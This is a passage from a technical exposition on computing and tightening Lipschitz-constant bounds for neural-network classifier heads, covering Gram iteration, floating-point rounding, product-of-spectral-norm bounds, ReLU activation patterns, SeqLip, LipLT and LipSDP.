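For diag(2, 1), increasing 1.997 by 1% gives c ≈ 2.017, and c²I − WᵀW is about diag(0.07, 3.07). Both entries are positive, so 2.017 is an upper bound. An increase of only 0.1% gives c ≈ 1.999, which makes the first entry negative. The test fails, so we have to try a larger c.

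The test uses a Cholesky factorisation, which writes a matrix as GᵀG with G triangular and breaks down if the matrix has a clearly negative eigenvalue. Rump's version allows for rounding, so a pass is a proof, but a failure is inconclusive. For an n × n matrix, the test takes about 4.7n³ operations, compared with 28n³ for the SVD bound described above. It also works on large sparse matrices, for which the SVD is impractical.

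### Choosing a method for a 1,000 × 2,048 head

All of these methods are practical for a matrix of this size. Gram iteration can use WWᵀ instead of WᵀW in the first round, because a matrix and its transpose have the same spectral norm. WWᵀ is 1,000 × 1,000 and WᵀW is 2,048 × 2,048, so using WWᵀ reduces the compute for ten rounds by a factor of about seven.

| Method | Position relative to ‖W‖ | Multiplications | Accuracy |
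|---|---|---|---|
| SVD | either side, by a rounding error | a few billion | close to the limit of the arithmetic |
| Power iteration | below | 4 million per round | depends on σ₂/σ₁ and the start vector |
| Frobenius norm | above | 2 million | up to 31.6 times too large |
| Gram iteration | above, apart from rounding | 11 billion for ten rounds | at most 0.4% too large after ten rounds |

Gram iteration is the natural choice for a guaranteed upper bound. An SVD is fine for a quick calculation if its result is increased slightly to cover rounding error, and Rump's formula makes that increase rigorous. Power iteration is useful as a check. Its value and the largest Euclidean norm of any row of W are both lower bounds, so an "upper bound" smaller than either one must be wrong.

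Tobler and colleagues found such a mistake in a robustness certifier by Leino and colleagues, which rescaled the vector incorrectly during power iteration. Tobler's team took an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next. This left the true Lipschitz constant almost unchanged, but the certifier computed a far smaller one. According to its output, 98.42% of the test images were both correctly classified and certified robust, yet the team found successful attacks within the certified distance on 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

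### Rounding in the computation of the bound

The proof that Gram iteration stays above ‖W‖ assumes exact arithmetic. After five rounds on diag(2, 1), the exact bound exceeds 2 by about 2⁻⁶⁹, while neighbouring 64-bit floating-point numbers just above 2 are 2⁻⁵¹ apart. The excess is smaller than the rounding error, so the computed bound can end up slightly below 2. This matters more as the iteration converges, because the excess shrinks.

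A sound calculation therefore adds a bound on the rounding error in each round. Suppose that the exact product is N = AᵀA and the computer produces Ñ. By the triangle inequality, ‖N‖ ≤ ‖Ñ‖ + ‖N − Ñ‖. Each entry of N is a sum of p products, and Murray bounds the total error by

‖N − Ñ‖ ≤ γ ‖A‖_F², with γ = pu / (1 − pu),

plus a negligible term for numbers too small to represent accurately. Here ‖A‖_F is the Frobenius norm of A and u is the largest relative error of a single operation, 2⁻⁵³ in 64-bit arithmetic. Rescaling causes a further rounding error, which the program measures and adds. Finally, it rounds all square roots upwards.

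These additions are tiny for an ImageNet head in 64-bit arithmetic. With p = 2,048, γ is about 2.3 × 10⁻¹³. Since ‖W‖_F² is at most 1,000 times ‖W‖², the error term in the first round raises the bound by at most about one part in 10 billion. In 32-bit arithmetic, u is 2⁻²⁴ and the same term could raise the bound by 6%. Classifier weights are usually 32-bit numbers, so it makes sense to convert them to 64-bit first, which introduces no error.

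Tobler and colleagues wrote a version of Gram iteration in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about its programs. Their program uses exact fractions to avoid rounding in the basic operations. To keep the fractions short, it truncates each matrix entry to 16 decimal places and adds back a bound on the resulting error. Dafny verified that the result is never below the spectral norm, assuming two standard facts about matrix norms. The bounds are also tight enough that, on a digit classifier, the verified program certified 95.74% of the test images, compared with 95.76% for the unverified program by Leino and colleagues. But exact fractions are slow, and the largest network took hours.

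Murray's version runs the matrix products in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic and tracks the rounding error. For the largest image network, it took 19.5 seconds on a laptop, compared with tens of hours for exact fractions. That network's first layer has 512 × 3,072 weights, about three quarters as many as an ImageNet head. On the three image networks where both methods were run, the results agreed to within 3.5 parts in 100 billion per layer. Murray proved the algorithm correct in the proof assistant Rocq, but the Python program that ran the experiments is not verified.

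### Rounding when the head runs

Even a perfect bound on ‖W‖ describes the head in exact arithmetic, and real heads run in floating point. Murray points out that a floating-point network has no Lipschitz constant at all, because rounding can move its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. No larger value of L can fix this. A sound guarantee needs a separate term:

change in the computed scores ≤ L ‖z − ẑ‖ + ρ(z) + ρ(ẑ),

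where ρ(z) bounds the rounding error in the scores for z. For a linear head it is roughly γ ‖W‖_F ‖z‖, or about 0.00012 ‖W‖_F ‖z‖ for 2,048 latent entries in 32-bit arithmetic. This is a worst case. *symveig* (2026), which computes proven error limits for eigenvalues, found that worst-case constants of this type are typically much larger than the errors that actually occur.

The extra term rarely matters for ordinary networks. Murray searched for pairs of nearby images showing that a certificate from the exact-fraction certifier was false. Murray found such pairs for all three image networks, but only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search among valid images found none at the usual distances of 0.14 to 0.3.

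The results changed when Murray deliberately added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and cancelled it with the output layer's biases. In exact arithmetic the scores stay almost the same, and the spectral norms do not change because they do not depend on biases. But the latent vector now has entries of about a million, so the output layer makes large rounding errors before its biases cancel the offset. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the exact-fraction certifier still certified 9,549 test images. For 24 of them, Murray found an image within the certified distance that the network classified differently. The other two networks had 204 and 370 such cases.

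Murray's certifier, which includes the rounding term, rejected all of these false certificates. On unmodified networks, the term usually lowered the certified share only slightly, as on the digit classifier, where it fell from 95.74% to 95.50%. On the hardest image task, however, the share fell from 46.1% to 18.9%. Those networks have eight or more hidden layers, and the rounding bound accumulates across them. A linear head has only one layer, so its rounding term stays small unless the latent vectors are very large.

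## How good is the product of spectral norms for a head with a hidden layer?

If we cut the network earlier, the head contains a hidden layer, and no single spectral norm gives its Lipschitz constant. For example, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, ends with three fully connected layers, and cutting it before the second one leaves a head with 4,096 inputs, 4,096 hidden neurons and 1,000 class scores. Kůr and colleagues tested their guarantees only on heads without hidden layers, because at earlier cuts they would have had to bound the constant instead of computing it.

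The standard bound multiplies the spectral norms of the layers. It is easy to compute, and it is always valid if we also multiply by the activation function's Lipschitz constant. The bound is exact for some heads and twice the true Lipschitz constant for others, and it can exceed the true constant by an arbitrarily large factor.

### Deriving the product bound

A head with one hidden layer computes g(z) = W₂ φ(W₁z + b). The matrix W₁ and the bias b produce one number for each hidden neuron, the activation function φ acts on each of these numbers separately, and W₂ turns the results into class scores. Now compare two latent vectors z and z′:

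1. The inputs to the hidden neurons differ by W₁(z − z′), which has length at most ‖W₁‖ ‖z − z′‖.
2. If the slope of φ never exceeds s in absolute value, φ moves each entry at most s times as far as its input moved, so the length of the difference grows by at most a factor of s.
3. W₂ stretches the result by at most ‖W₂‖.

Together these steps give the product bound:

‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ ‖W₂‖ · s · ‖W₁‖ · ‖z − z′‖.

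The chain rule gives the same bound. The Jacobian of g is W₂DW₁, where D is a diagonal matrix holding the slope of φ at each hidden neuron. The Lipschitz constant of g is the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian over all inputs. The norm of a product of matrices is at most the product of their norms, and ‖D‖ is at most s, so the Lipschitz constant is at most s‖W₂‖‖W₁‖.

Scaman and Virmaux trace this bound to a 2014 paper by Szegedy and colleagues on adversarial examples. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) calls it arguably the most popular Lipschitz bound for large networks. The paper suggests computing it with power iteration, but a guarantee requires a true upper bound on both norms, for example from Gram iteration.

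We can also bound the Lipschitz constant of the score of class i alone by replacing W₂ with its i-th row. For the gap between the scores of classes i and j, we replace W₂ with the difference between its i-th and j-th rows, as for a linear head.

Heads with more layers have more factors in the product. If a layer adds its input back to its output, as ResNet blocks do, its constant is at most 1 plus the constant of the layer without that addition. Luo and colleagues prove more generally that you can bound the constant of a network with branches by multiplying the constants along each path from input to output and adding the products.

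### The largest slope of the activation function

The factor s depends on the activation function. Luo and colleagues list the values and derive most of them.

| Activation | Formula | Slope range | Factor s |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, t) | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Tanh | tanh(t) | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Softplus | ln(1 + eᵗ) | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ) | 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 |
| SiLU (or Swish) | t · sigmoid(t) | −0.10 to 1.10 | 1.10 |
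| GELU | t · Φ(t) | −0.13 to 1.13 | 1.13 |

In the formula for GELU, Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Let q(t) be the density of that variable. The slope of GELU is then Φ(t) + t·q(t). Since the derivative of q(t) is −t·q(t), the derivative of the slope is

q(t) + q(t) − t²·q(t) = (2 − t²)·q(t).

This is positive when t is between −√2 and √2 and negative outside that range, so the slope is largest at t = √2, where it equals 0.921 + 0.208 ≈ 1.129. The smallest slope, at t = −√2, is 1 − 1.129 = −0.129.

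A factor that is too large only loosens the bound. Scaman and Virmaux give the sigmoid a constant of 1, as do Runkel, Etmann and colleagues (2021) in *Depthwise Separable Convolutions Allow for Fast and Memory-Efficient Spectral Normalization*, which makes the bound four times as large as necessary. Leaving out the factor for GELU can make the bound too small. If W₁ = W₂ = 1, the head is GELU itself and the product of the norms is 1, but the slope reaches 1.129. Methods that require a slope range of 0 to 1, such as those of Syed and Hu, do not cover GELU or SiLU without modification.

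### Dropout, normalisation and gates

Real heads often contain other steps between the two matrices, and these affect the bound very differently.

**Dropout** switches off random neurons during training and usually scales up the rest. At inference it does nothing, so its factor is 1.

Batch normalisation shifts and rescales the input of each hidden neuron. During training, the shift and scale depend on the other images in the batch. At inference the network uses stored values, so the step is affine. It multiplies entry i by γᵢ / √(vᵢ + ε), where γᵢ is a learned scale, vᵢ is a stored variance, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Runkel and colleagues left batch normalisation out of their networks because γᵢ and the stored standard deviations both change the Lipschitz constant.

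It is better to multiply each row of W₁ by its own batch normalisation factor and then take the spectral norm than to multiply the bound by the largest factor. For example, if W₁ = diag(0.1, 10) and the factors are 10 and 0.1, using the largest factor gives 10 × 10 = 100, while merging the factors into W₁ gives the identity matrix, whose norm is 1. Merging never gives a larger bound, because the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms.

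**Layer normalisation** subtracts the mean of the vector's own entries and divides by √(variance + ε), which is roughly their standard deviation. If the entries are nearly equal, the divisor is tiny and small changes are magnified. The steepest slope is the largest learned scale times 1/√ε, which is about 316 for the common setting ε = 10⁻⁵. At a vector whose entries have a standard deviation of 1, the slope is only about 1 times that scale. The bound is finite but can be hundreds of times too large for the vectors the head receives.

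**Gated units** multiply two functions of the input, so they usually have no Lipschitz constant. For example, t · max(0, t) equals t² for positive t and gets steeper without limit. A sigmoid gate has the same problem, because the effect of changing t₂ in t₁ · sigmoid(t₂) is proportional to t₁, which can be arbitrarily large. Khromov and Singh report no upper bound for vision transformers in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* for the same reason, since attention layers also multiply functions of the input. A bound is possible only if we limit the size of the latent vectors and of their reconstructions. For t · max(0, t) with t between −10 and 10, the constant is 20.

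### Why the product overshoots

The function |t| is a small head with a hidden layer, because

|t| = max(0, t) + max(0, −t).

Here W₁ is a column with entries 1 and −1, and W₂ is the row (1, 1). Both have spectral norm √2, so the product bound is 2. The true Lipschitz constant is 1, so the tightness ratio is 0.5.

When t changes, W₁ moves the inputs of the two hidden neurons in opposite directions, along (1, −1), but W₂ responds most strongly when the two neurons move together, along (1, 1). The product bound allows for the worst case of one matrix feeding straight into the worst case of the other. ReLU can't align the two here. It can only block one of the two movements, which leaves half of the effect the bound allows for.

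The product can also be exact. Let W₁ have the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and let W₂ again be (1, 1). Both spectral norms are √2, so the bound is 2. Where both neurons are active, the output is 2z₁, so the Lipschitz constant is also 2.

The product of spectral norms can exceed the true Lipschitz constant by any factor, even with one hidden layer. If W₁ and W₂ are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix, the product is 1, which is exact. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the function the head computes, because max(0, 10t) = 10 · max(0, t). But ‖W₁‖ is now 10 and ‖W₂‖ is still 1, so the product is 10. A factor of 1,000 would give a product of 1,000. Undoing such rescalings is one of several ways to tighten the bound with little computation.

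### An exact formula for ReLU

A ReLU neuron is on if its input is positive and off otherwise. The diagonal matrix D records the hidden layer's on/off pattern, with 1 for each neuron that is on and 0 for the rest. All latent vectors with the same pattern form a region, and inside it the head is affine with matrix W₂DW₁. The argument for linear heads applies there, so the largest stretch within the region is ‖W₂DW₁‖.

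A straight line from z to z′ passes through finitely many regions. On each piece, the output moves at most ‖W₂DW₁‖ times as far as the input, for the pattern D of that region. Adding up the pieces gives

L = the largest ‖W₂DW₁‖ over all patterns D that fill a region.

Consider a head with two latent entries, where W₁ has the rows (1, 0.1) and (−1, 0.1), W₂ is (1, 1) and b is zero. The spectral norms are both √2, so the product is 2. The patterns give:

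- both neurons on: W₂DW₁ = (0, 0.2), with length 0.2
- only the first on: (1, 0.1), with length 1.005
- only the second on: (−1, 0.1), with length 1.005
- both off: 0

The constant is 1.005, about half the product.

In this head every pattern fills a region because W₁ has full row rank, meaning that none of its rows is a linear combination of the others. The equation W₁z + b = a therefore has a solution for every a, so we can produce any pattern by choosing an a with the matching signs. For example, a = (1, −1) turns the first neuron on and the second off, and solving for z gives z = (1, 0). Full row rank requires at least as many latent entries as hidden neurons. Heads that narrow towards the output meet this requirement, and the rows of their W₁ are almost never exactly dependent after training.

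If the hidden layer is wider than the latent vector, some activation patterns may never occur. For example, the function max(0, t) − max(0, −t) equals t, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The slope would be 2 if both neurons were on, but no t turns on both. If we add a bias of 1 to each neuron, both are on for t between −1 and 1, and the slope there is 2. So the biases can affect the true constant of such a head, although they never affect the product bound.

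This also limits a popular lower bound on the true constant, ‖W₂W₁‖, which is the constant of the head with its activations removed. Zhou and Schoellig (2019) use it in *An Analysis of the Expressiveness of Deep Neural Network Architectures*. For ReLU, ‖W₂W₁‖ is the norm for the activation pattern with every neuron on. If W₁ has full row rank, this pattern occurs and the lower bound is correct. But for max(0, t) − max(0, −t), ‖W₂W₁‖ is 2 and the true constant is 1.

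The formula also covers smooth activations. If each slope can lie anywhere in a range, ‖W₂DW₁‖ reaches its maximum with each slope at either end of its range, because the norm is a convex function of the slopes and so is largest at a corner. For tanh and softplus the ends are 0 and 1, so if W₁ has full row rank, their heads have the same constant as a ReLU head with the same weights. For GELU, each diagonal entry of D is either −0.129 or 1.129.

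Latent vectors that come from a ReLU layer have no negative entries, so some patterns may not occur even if W₁ has full row rank. The maximum over all patterns is still a valid upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, because including patterns that never occur cannot lower it.

### Why nobody can compute it for large heads

With m hidden neurons there are 2ᵐ patterns. For 20 neurons that is about a million, which a computer can check. For the 4,096 hidden neurons of the AlexNet head, the count has 1,234 digits.

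A head with one output and all output weights equal to 1 illustrates the difficulty. Then W₂DW₁ is the sum of the rows of W₁ whose neurons are on, and the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest vector we can get by adding up some of the rows. We can't decide row by row which to include, because whether a row helps depends on which others we have chosen.

To prove that the general problem is NP-hard, Scaman and Virmaux showed that a fast method for it would also solve a problem already known to be hard. That problem asks for the largest value of

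(h₁ · x)² + (h₂ · x)² + … + (hₙ · x)²,

where h₁, …, hₙ are given vectors and each entry of x must lie between 0 and 1. They build a head whose W₁ has the columns h₁, …, hₙ and whose W₂ is a row of ones. If the hidden neurons have slopes x, the Jacobian is a row with the entries h₁ · x, …, hₙ · x, and its squared length is exactly the sum above. In the hard version of the problem W₁ is invertible, so every on/off pattern occurs, and by convexity the maximum lies at one of them. The squared Lipschitz constant of the head is therefore the answer to the original problem.

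The problem would be easier with few latent entries, because n neurons divide a d-dimensional space into at most about nᵈ regions. With 2 latent entries, 100 neurons create at most 5,051 regions. But the computing time rises steeply with d, and recent work suggests that this is unavoidable. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that going through all the regions is essentially the best possible method, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Its result for one hidden layer covers every p-norm, including the Euclidean norm.

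*Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) extends the Euclidean result to heads that only add up ReLU neurons, with no biases and all output weights equal to 1. For these heads, the longest-sum formula is exact even if the hidden layer is wider than the input. To see why, let u be the longest sum and feed u into the head. The neurons that turn on are exactly those whose rows have a positive dot product with u. Let v be the sum of these rows. The dot product of v with u is at least that of u with itself, so v is at least as long as u, and its pattern occurs at the input u.

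Approximation is harder still with a second hidden layer. *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026) summarises earlier proofs that approximating the constant within any fixed factor is NP-hard for such networks. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) proves a related result under the same hypothesis. When distances are measured in the 1-norm or the ∞-norm, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor much better than the size of the network.

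These hardness results concern the worst possible weights. Unless P = NP, no fast method gives the exact Lipschitz constant for every head with one hidden layer, or approximates it within a fixed factor for every head with two. The constant may be much easier to compute for a particular trained head, and a valid upper bound is always available.

### Misaligned singular vectors

Scaman and Virmaux explain the slack in terms of singular vectors. Let u be the direction in which W₁ produces its largest output, and let v be the direction to which W₂ is most sensitive, both of length 1. The product bound is exact only if the activation can turn u into a multiple of v with no loss. A ReLU layer can only delete entries, so the best it can achieve is

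m = the largest |d₁u₁v₁ + d₂u₂v₂ + …| with every dᵢ equal to 0 or 1.

For |t|, u is (1, −1)/√2 and v is (1, 1)/√2. Keeping only the first entry gives m = ½, which equals the tightness ratio. If W₁ and W₂ each have a single nonzero singular value and every pattern occurs, the Lipschitz constant is m times the product of the spectral norms. This also holds for |t|, even though some patterns never occur, because the pattern that gives m does occur.

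In high dimensions, two random directions u and v give m ≈ 1/π ≈ 0.32. The best choice is to keep either the entries where uᵢvᵢ is positive or those where it is negative, and the two sums are about equal in size. Each entry of a random unit vector with n entries behaves like a standard normal variable divided by √n. The average absolute value of a standard normal variable is √(2/π), so the products |uᵢvᵢ| add up to about 2/π, and half of that comes from the positive products.

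The product would therefore be about three times too large for a head with random singular vectors, but only if one singular value dominates in each matrix. Let r₁ and r₂ be the ratios of the second singular value to the first in W₁ and W₂. For one hidden layer, the proof by Scaman and Virmaux gives

(tightness ratio)² ≤ (1 − r₁² − r₂²) m² + r₁² + r₂² + r₁²r₂²

as long as r₁² + r₂² is at most 1. With m = 1/π and both ratios equal to 0.1, the tightness ratio is at most 0.35. With both ratios at 0.5 the limit is 0.78, and above about 0.64 the formula no longer shows any slack. If several singular values are nearly as large as the first, W₁ has many strong output directions and W₂ many sensitive input directions, so some pair is likely to match well.

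For random Gaussian weights, Zhou and Schoellig use results on random matrices to estimate both ends of the range, ‖W₂W₁‖ and the product of spectral norms. If every layer has n neurons and the weights have standard deviation w, the expected product for one hidden layer is at most 4w²n, and they estimate ‖W₂W₁‖ at roughly 2w²n. The product is then at most about twice the Lipschitz constant. The factor of π is therefore not typical of untrained heads, but trained weights need not resemble either model.

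### SeqLip and its greedy search

Scaman and Virmaux turned this analysis into an algorithm, SeqLip. For a head with one hidden layer, SeqLip is the largest ‖W₂DW₁‖ over all on/off patterns D, so it is exact if W₁ has full row rank. For a deeper network, it uses the singular value decomposition to split each inner matrix into two halves, one for the activation layer before it and one for the activation layer after it. It then maximises over each activation layer's patterns separately, and the product of the maxima is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

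When a layer has more than about 20 neurons, checking every pattern takes too long. Greedy SeqLip instead starts from some set of slopes and adjusts them until the norm stops increasing. The result is not a certificate, because the search can stop before it reaches the maximum and return a number that is too small. Power iteration has the same problem.

The search can fail on a head with one latent entry, such as W₁ = (3, −2, −2) as a column and W₂ = (1, 1, 1). For positive t, only the first neuron is on and the slope is 3. For negative t, the other two are on and the slope is −4, so the constant is 4. If the search starts with the first neuron, which has the largest weight, it stops at 3, because turning on either of the others lowers the norm to 1 and turning off the first lowers it to 0. But if a reconstruction changes t from −1 to −2, the score moves by 4, which is more than 3. The product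 bound, √17 × √3 ≈ 7.14, is loose but valid.

In practice the search seems to come close to the exact SeqLip value. Scaman and Virmaux found that it was within 1% whenever they could compute both. In their ten-layer test network, it returned 2463.36, slightly below the 2463.44 from the full search. For large layers they also keep only the 200 largest singular values of each matrix, which can lower the result further. This gave 5.45 million for AlexNet, compared with 36.2 million for the product of spectral norms, and they call the smaller number an approximation of an upper bound.

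For a head with one hidden layer, when W₁ has full row rank, every activation pattern D occurs for some input, so each ‖W₂DW₁‖ is a proven lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. If the greedy search finds a pattern with norm 8 and the product of spectral norms is 10, the product is at most 25% larger than the constant.

### How loose is the product in trained networks?

To measure slack, we need a good estimate of the true constant. Scaman and Virmaux got one by training networks with only two inputs, so that they could search the whole input space on a fine grid. Each hidden layer had 20 ReLU neurons, and the networks learned a smooth random function from 15,000 points.

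| Linear layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Grid search | Grid search / product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 72.9 | 7.1 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 130.2 | 6.5 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 0.0009 |

The grid search gives a lower estimate, so the true ratios could be slightly higher. The largest slope found on the training data was lower still, at 4.4 for the four-layer network. That network's product is about five times the grid value, which is a factor of 1.7 for each of its three hidden layers if spread evenly. The other networks give factors between 1.9 and 2.2 per hidden layer. If the pattern extended to a single hidden layer, the product would be too large by a factor of about two, but Scaman and Virmaux did not test such a network here.

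Khromov and Singh tracked the gap during training by comparing the product bound with the largest Jacobian norm over the training examples, which is a lower estimate of the Lipschitz constant. They trained fully connected ReLU networks with hidden widths of 256 and 65,536 on MNIST1D, a small dataset of one-dimensional signals derived from handwritten digits, and averaged the results over four runs.

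| Hidden width | Growth of lower estimate | Growth of product bound |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 63 times | 66 times |
| 65,536 | 40 times | 10 times |

The paper says that the two estimates start at similar values and rapidly drift apart, which is true of their difference because both grow so much. But the growth factors imply that their ratio hardly changed at width 256 and shrank about fourfold at width 65,536. So in these shallow networks, training raised the Lipschitz constant far more than the relative slack in the bound.

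The gap between the lower estimate and the product could mean that the product is loose or that the training images missed the steepest points. Adding test images and random mixtures of images raised the lower estimate only a little, leaving it much closer to its old value than to the product. In a second experiment, a ReLU classifier learned to separate three classes of points in a square. The training points gave a lower estimate of 135.8, and a million points spread across the whole square gave 144.2. The product was 389.1, about 2.7 times the larger estimate. The steepest slopes lay near the boundaries between classes, where there were also training points nearby, which explains why the training points alone gave nearly as high an estimate.

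The product is useless for deep networks. For a full ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Khromov and Singh found a gap of about 40 orders of magnitude between the two estimates. For a ResNet-18, they looked for steeper points by mixing the 1,000 images with the largest Jacobian norms, and the norms rose by less than a factor of two. The gap doesn't affect a linear head on a ResNet-50 cut before its last layer, because the head's Lipschitz constant is known exactly.

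A small product of spectral norms need not be a tight bound. *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (2026) reports a shallow ReLU decoder trained with spectral normalisation. Each of its matrices has a norm between 1.00 and 1.08, and their product is between 1.03 and 1.08. The resulting bound is small, but without a lower estimate of the Lipschitz constant we can't tell how loose it is. If we divide both matrices of the |t| head by √2, the product falls to 1. The head then computes |t|/2, whose constant is 0.5, so the tightness ratio is still 0.5.

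For a concept explanation, this slack multiplies the slack that a linear head already has. Kůr and colleagues found that the fidelity error was a quarter of L × RE for a ResNet-50 cut before its last layer. If a head with a hidden layer had the same ratio and its product bound were twice L, the fidelity error would be an eighth of the guaranteed limit. If the product were five times L, it would be a twentieth.

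## Which tighter bounds are worth computing for a shallow head?

For a head with one hidden layer, g(z) = W₂φ(W₁z + b), the product bound can be loose because W₁ and W₂ are misaligned or because the weights are badly scaled. Computing one more spectral norm reduces the slack from misalignment, and rescaling the hidden neurons reduces the slack from bad scaling. Both take seconds. LipSDP, a convex optimisation method, addresses both problems at once and gives a tighter bound, but it can take many minutes for a head with thousands of hidden neurons.

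### A bound from three spectral norms

Suppose that the slopes of φ lie between 0 and 1, as for ReLU, tanh and softplus. We can split φ into half the identity plus a remainder:

φ(t) = t/2 + ψ(t).

The slopes of ψ lie between −½ and ½. For ReLU, ψ(t) is |t|/2. The head becomes

g(z) = ½W₂W₁z + W₂ψ(W₁z + b) + a constant.

The linear part has Lipschitz constant ½‖W₂W₁‖. By the product bound, the part with ψ has a constant of at most ½‖W₂‖‖W₁‖. Therefore

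L ≤ ½‖W₂W₁‖ + ½‖W₂‖‖W₁‖.

Since ‖W₂W₁‖ ≤ ‖W₂‖‖W₁‖, this three-norm bound is always between half the product ‖W₂‖‖W₁‖ and the full product. For the |t| head, W₂W₁ is 0 and the product is 2, so the bound is 1, half the product, which is exact. For the earlier head whose W₁ has the rows (1, 0.1) and (−1, 0.1), the bound is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 2 = 1.1, and the true constant is 1.005.

Subtracting a multiple of t other than t/2 would not improve the bound. If we subtract ct, the bound is c‖W₂W₁‖ + max(c, 1 − c)‖W₂‖‖W₁‖, which is smallest at c = ½.

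The idea goes back to *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators* (Combettes and Pesquet, 2019), which describes activations as weighted averages of the identity and a function with Lipschitz constant 1. For ReLU, that function is |t| and both weights are ½. With two hidden layers, the same argument gives a bound that averages four products of norms. On 1,000 small random networks, this bound was about 0.67 times the plain product of the layers' norms. Taking the worst on/off pattern instead gave 0.45 times the product, but this is practical only for small networks like these, which had 16 hidden neurons and so 65,536 patterns.

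Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, reached the same bound through a loop transformation, a technique from control theory that shifts a nonlinearity by a linear function. Their version, LipLT, covers any slope range from α to β:

L ≤ (α + β)/2 · ‖W₂W₁‖ + (β − α)/2 · ‖W₂‖‖W₁‖.

For GELU, whose slopes run from −0.129 to 1.129, the two factors are 0.5 and 0.629. For the sigmoid they are both 0.125.

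The bound for the gap between two class scores is ½‖rW₁‖ + ½‖r‖‖W₁‖, where r is the difference between their rows of W₂. A head with 1,000 classes has 499,500 pairs, but we need to compute the only spectral norm, ‖W₁‖, and the matrix W₂W₁ just once. Each pair then requires only the lengths of two row differences, one from W₂ and one from W₂W₁.

Bounding each gap directly can matter more than the choice of algorithm. Fazlyab and colleagues compared average bounds on the gaps for a seven-layer classifier of handwritten digits. The product bound with the √2 rule gave 2,760, the product bound applied directly to each gap gave 266, and LipLT applied to each gap gave 64. For a head with one hidden layer, LipLT can improve on the product bound by at most a factor of two, because the three-norm bound is at least half the product.

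### Rescaling the hidden neurons

The three-norm bound still depends on how each neuron's weights are split between W₁ and W₂. For example,

0.1 · ReLU(10x) + 10 · ReLU(−0.1x) = |x|.

If W₁ has entries 10 and −0.1, and W₂ has entries 0.1 and 10, both norms are about 10. Their product is then about 100 and the three-norm bound is about 50, although the true constant is 1. If we divide the first neuron's incoming weight by 10 and multiply its outgoing weight by 10, and do the reverse for the second neuron, the head computes the same function in the form ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The product of the norms is now 2 and the three-norm bound is 1.

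In general, we can multiply row j of W₁ by any positive number cⱼ and divide column j of W₂ by the same number. A simple choice is to make the row and the column equally long, which takes

cⱼ = √(length of column j of W₂ / length of row j of W₁).

In the example, this gives the right values, 0.1 and 10. But equal lengths can also raise the product. If W₁ is the column (1, 0.5) and W₂ is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, the product rises from 1.12 to 1.22. Every choice of scales gives a valid bound, so we can try several and keep the smallest bound.

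Rescaling works for smooth activations too, even though tanh(10t) is not 10 · tanh(t). The change in the scores between two latent vectors is W₂DW₁(z − z′), where D is a diagonal matrix of slopes. If C is the diagonal matrix of scales, C and D commute, so

W₂DW₁ = (W₂C⁻¹) D (CW₁).

The weights in the head stay as they are, and only the matrices in the bound change.

Finding the best scales is a convex problem. Let T = C². If ‖W₂C⁻¹‖ ≤ 1, which means that T − W₂ᵀW₂ has no negative eigenvalues, the rescaled product is at most the square root of ‖W₁ᵀTW₁‖. Fazlyab and colleagues replace ½‖W₂‖‖W₁‖ with half of this square root in their refined bound. They also give formulas for T that need no solver. One sets each diagonal entry of T to the sum of the absolute values in the same row of W₂ᵀW₂. For the badly scaled |x| head, this choice lowers the three-norm bound from 50 to 5.05 without rescaling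 the head first.

### LipSDP

The three-norm bound treats the hidden layer as a whole and uses only the largest slope of ψ. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced LipSDP, which uses the slope range of each neuron separately.

Take two latent vectors that differ by δ. Let pⱼ be the resulting change in the input of neuron j, and let qⱼ be the change in its output. If the slopes lie between 0 and 1, then qⱼ lies between 0 and pⱼ, so qⱼ(pⱼ − qⱼ) ≥ 0. Now choose a multiplier λⱼ ≥ 0 for each neuron, and suppose that some number ρ satisfies

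‖W₂q‖² + 2 Σ λⱼqⱼ(pⱼ − qⱼ) ≤ ρ‖δ‖² for all vectors δ and q, with p = W₁δ.

The sum cannot be negative for a real change in the head, so ‖W₂q‖² ≤ ρ‖δ‖², and √ρ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

The condition is quadratic in δ and q, so we can write it as a matrix inequality. Let T be the diagonal matrix of the multipliers. The block matrix with the rows

- (−ρI, W₁ᵀT)
- (TW₁, W₂ᵀW₂ − 2T)

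must have no positive eigenvalues. For a general slope range, the off-diagonal blocks are multiplied by α + β, and the top-left block gains the term −2αβW₁ᵀTW₁. All entries are linear in ρ and T, so finding the smallest ρ is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard solvers can handle. The original theorem assumes that slopes are never negative, but the 2023 paper by Fazlyab and colleagues points out that it also holds for a negative α, so it covers GELU and SiLU.

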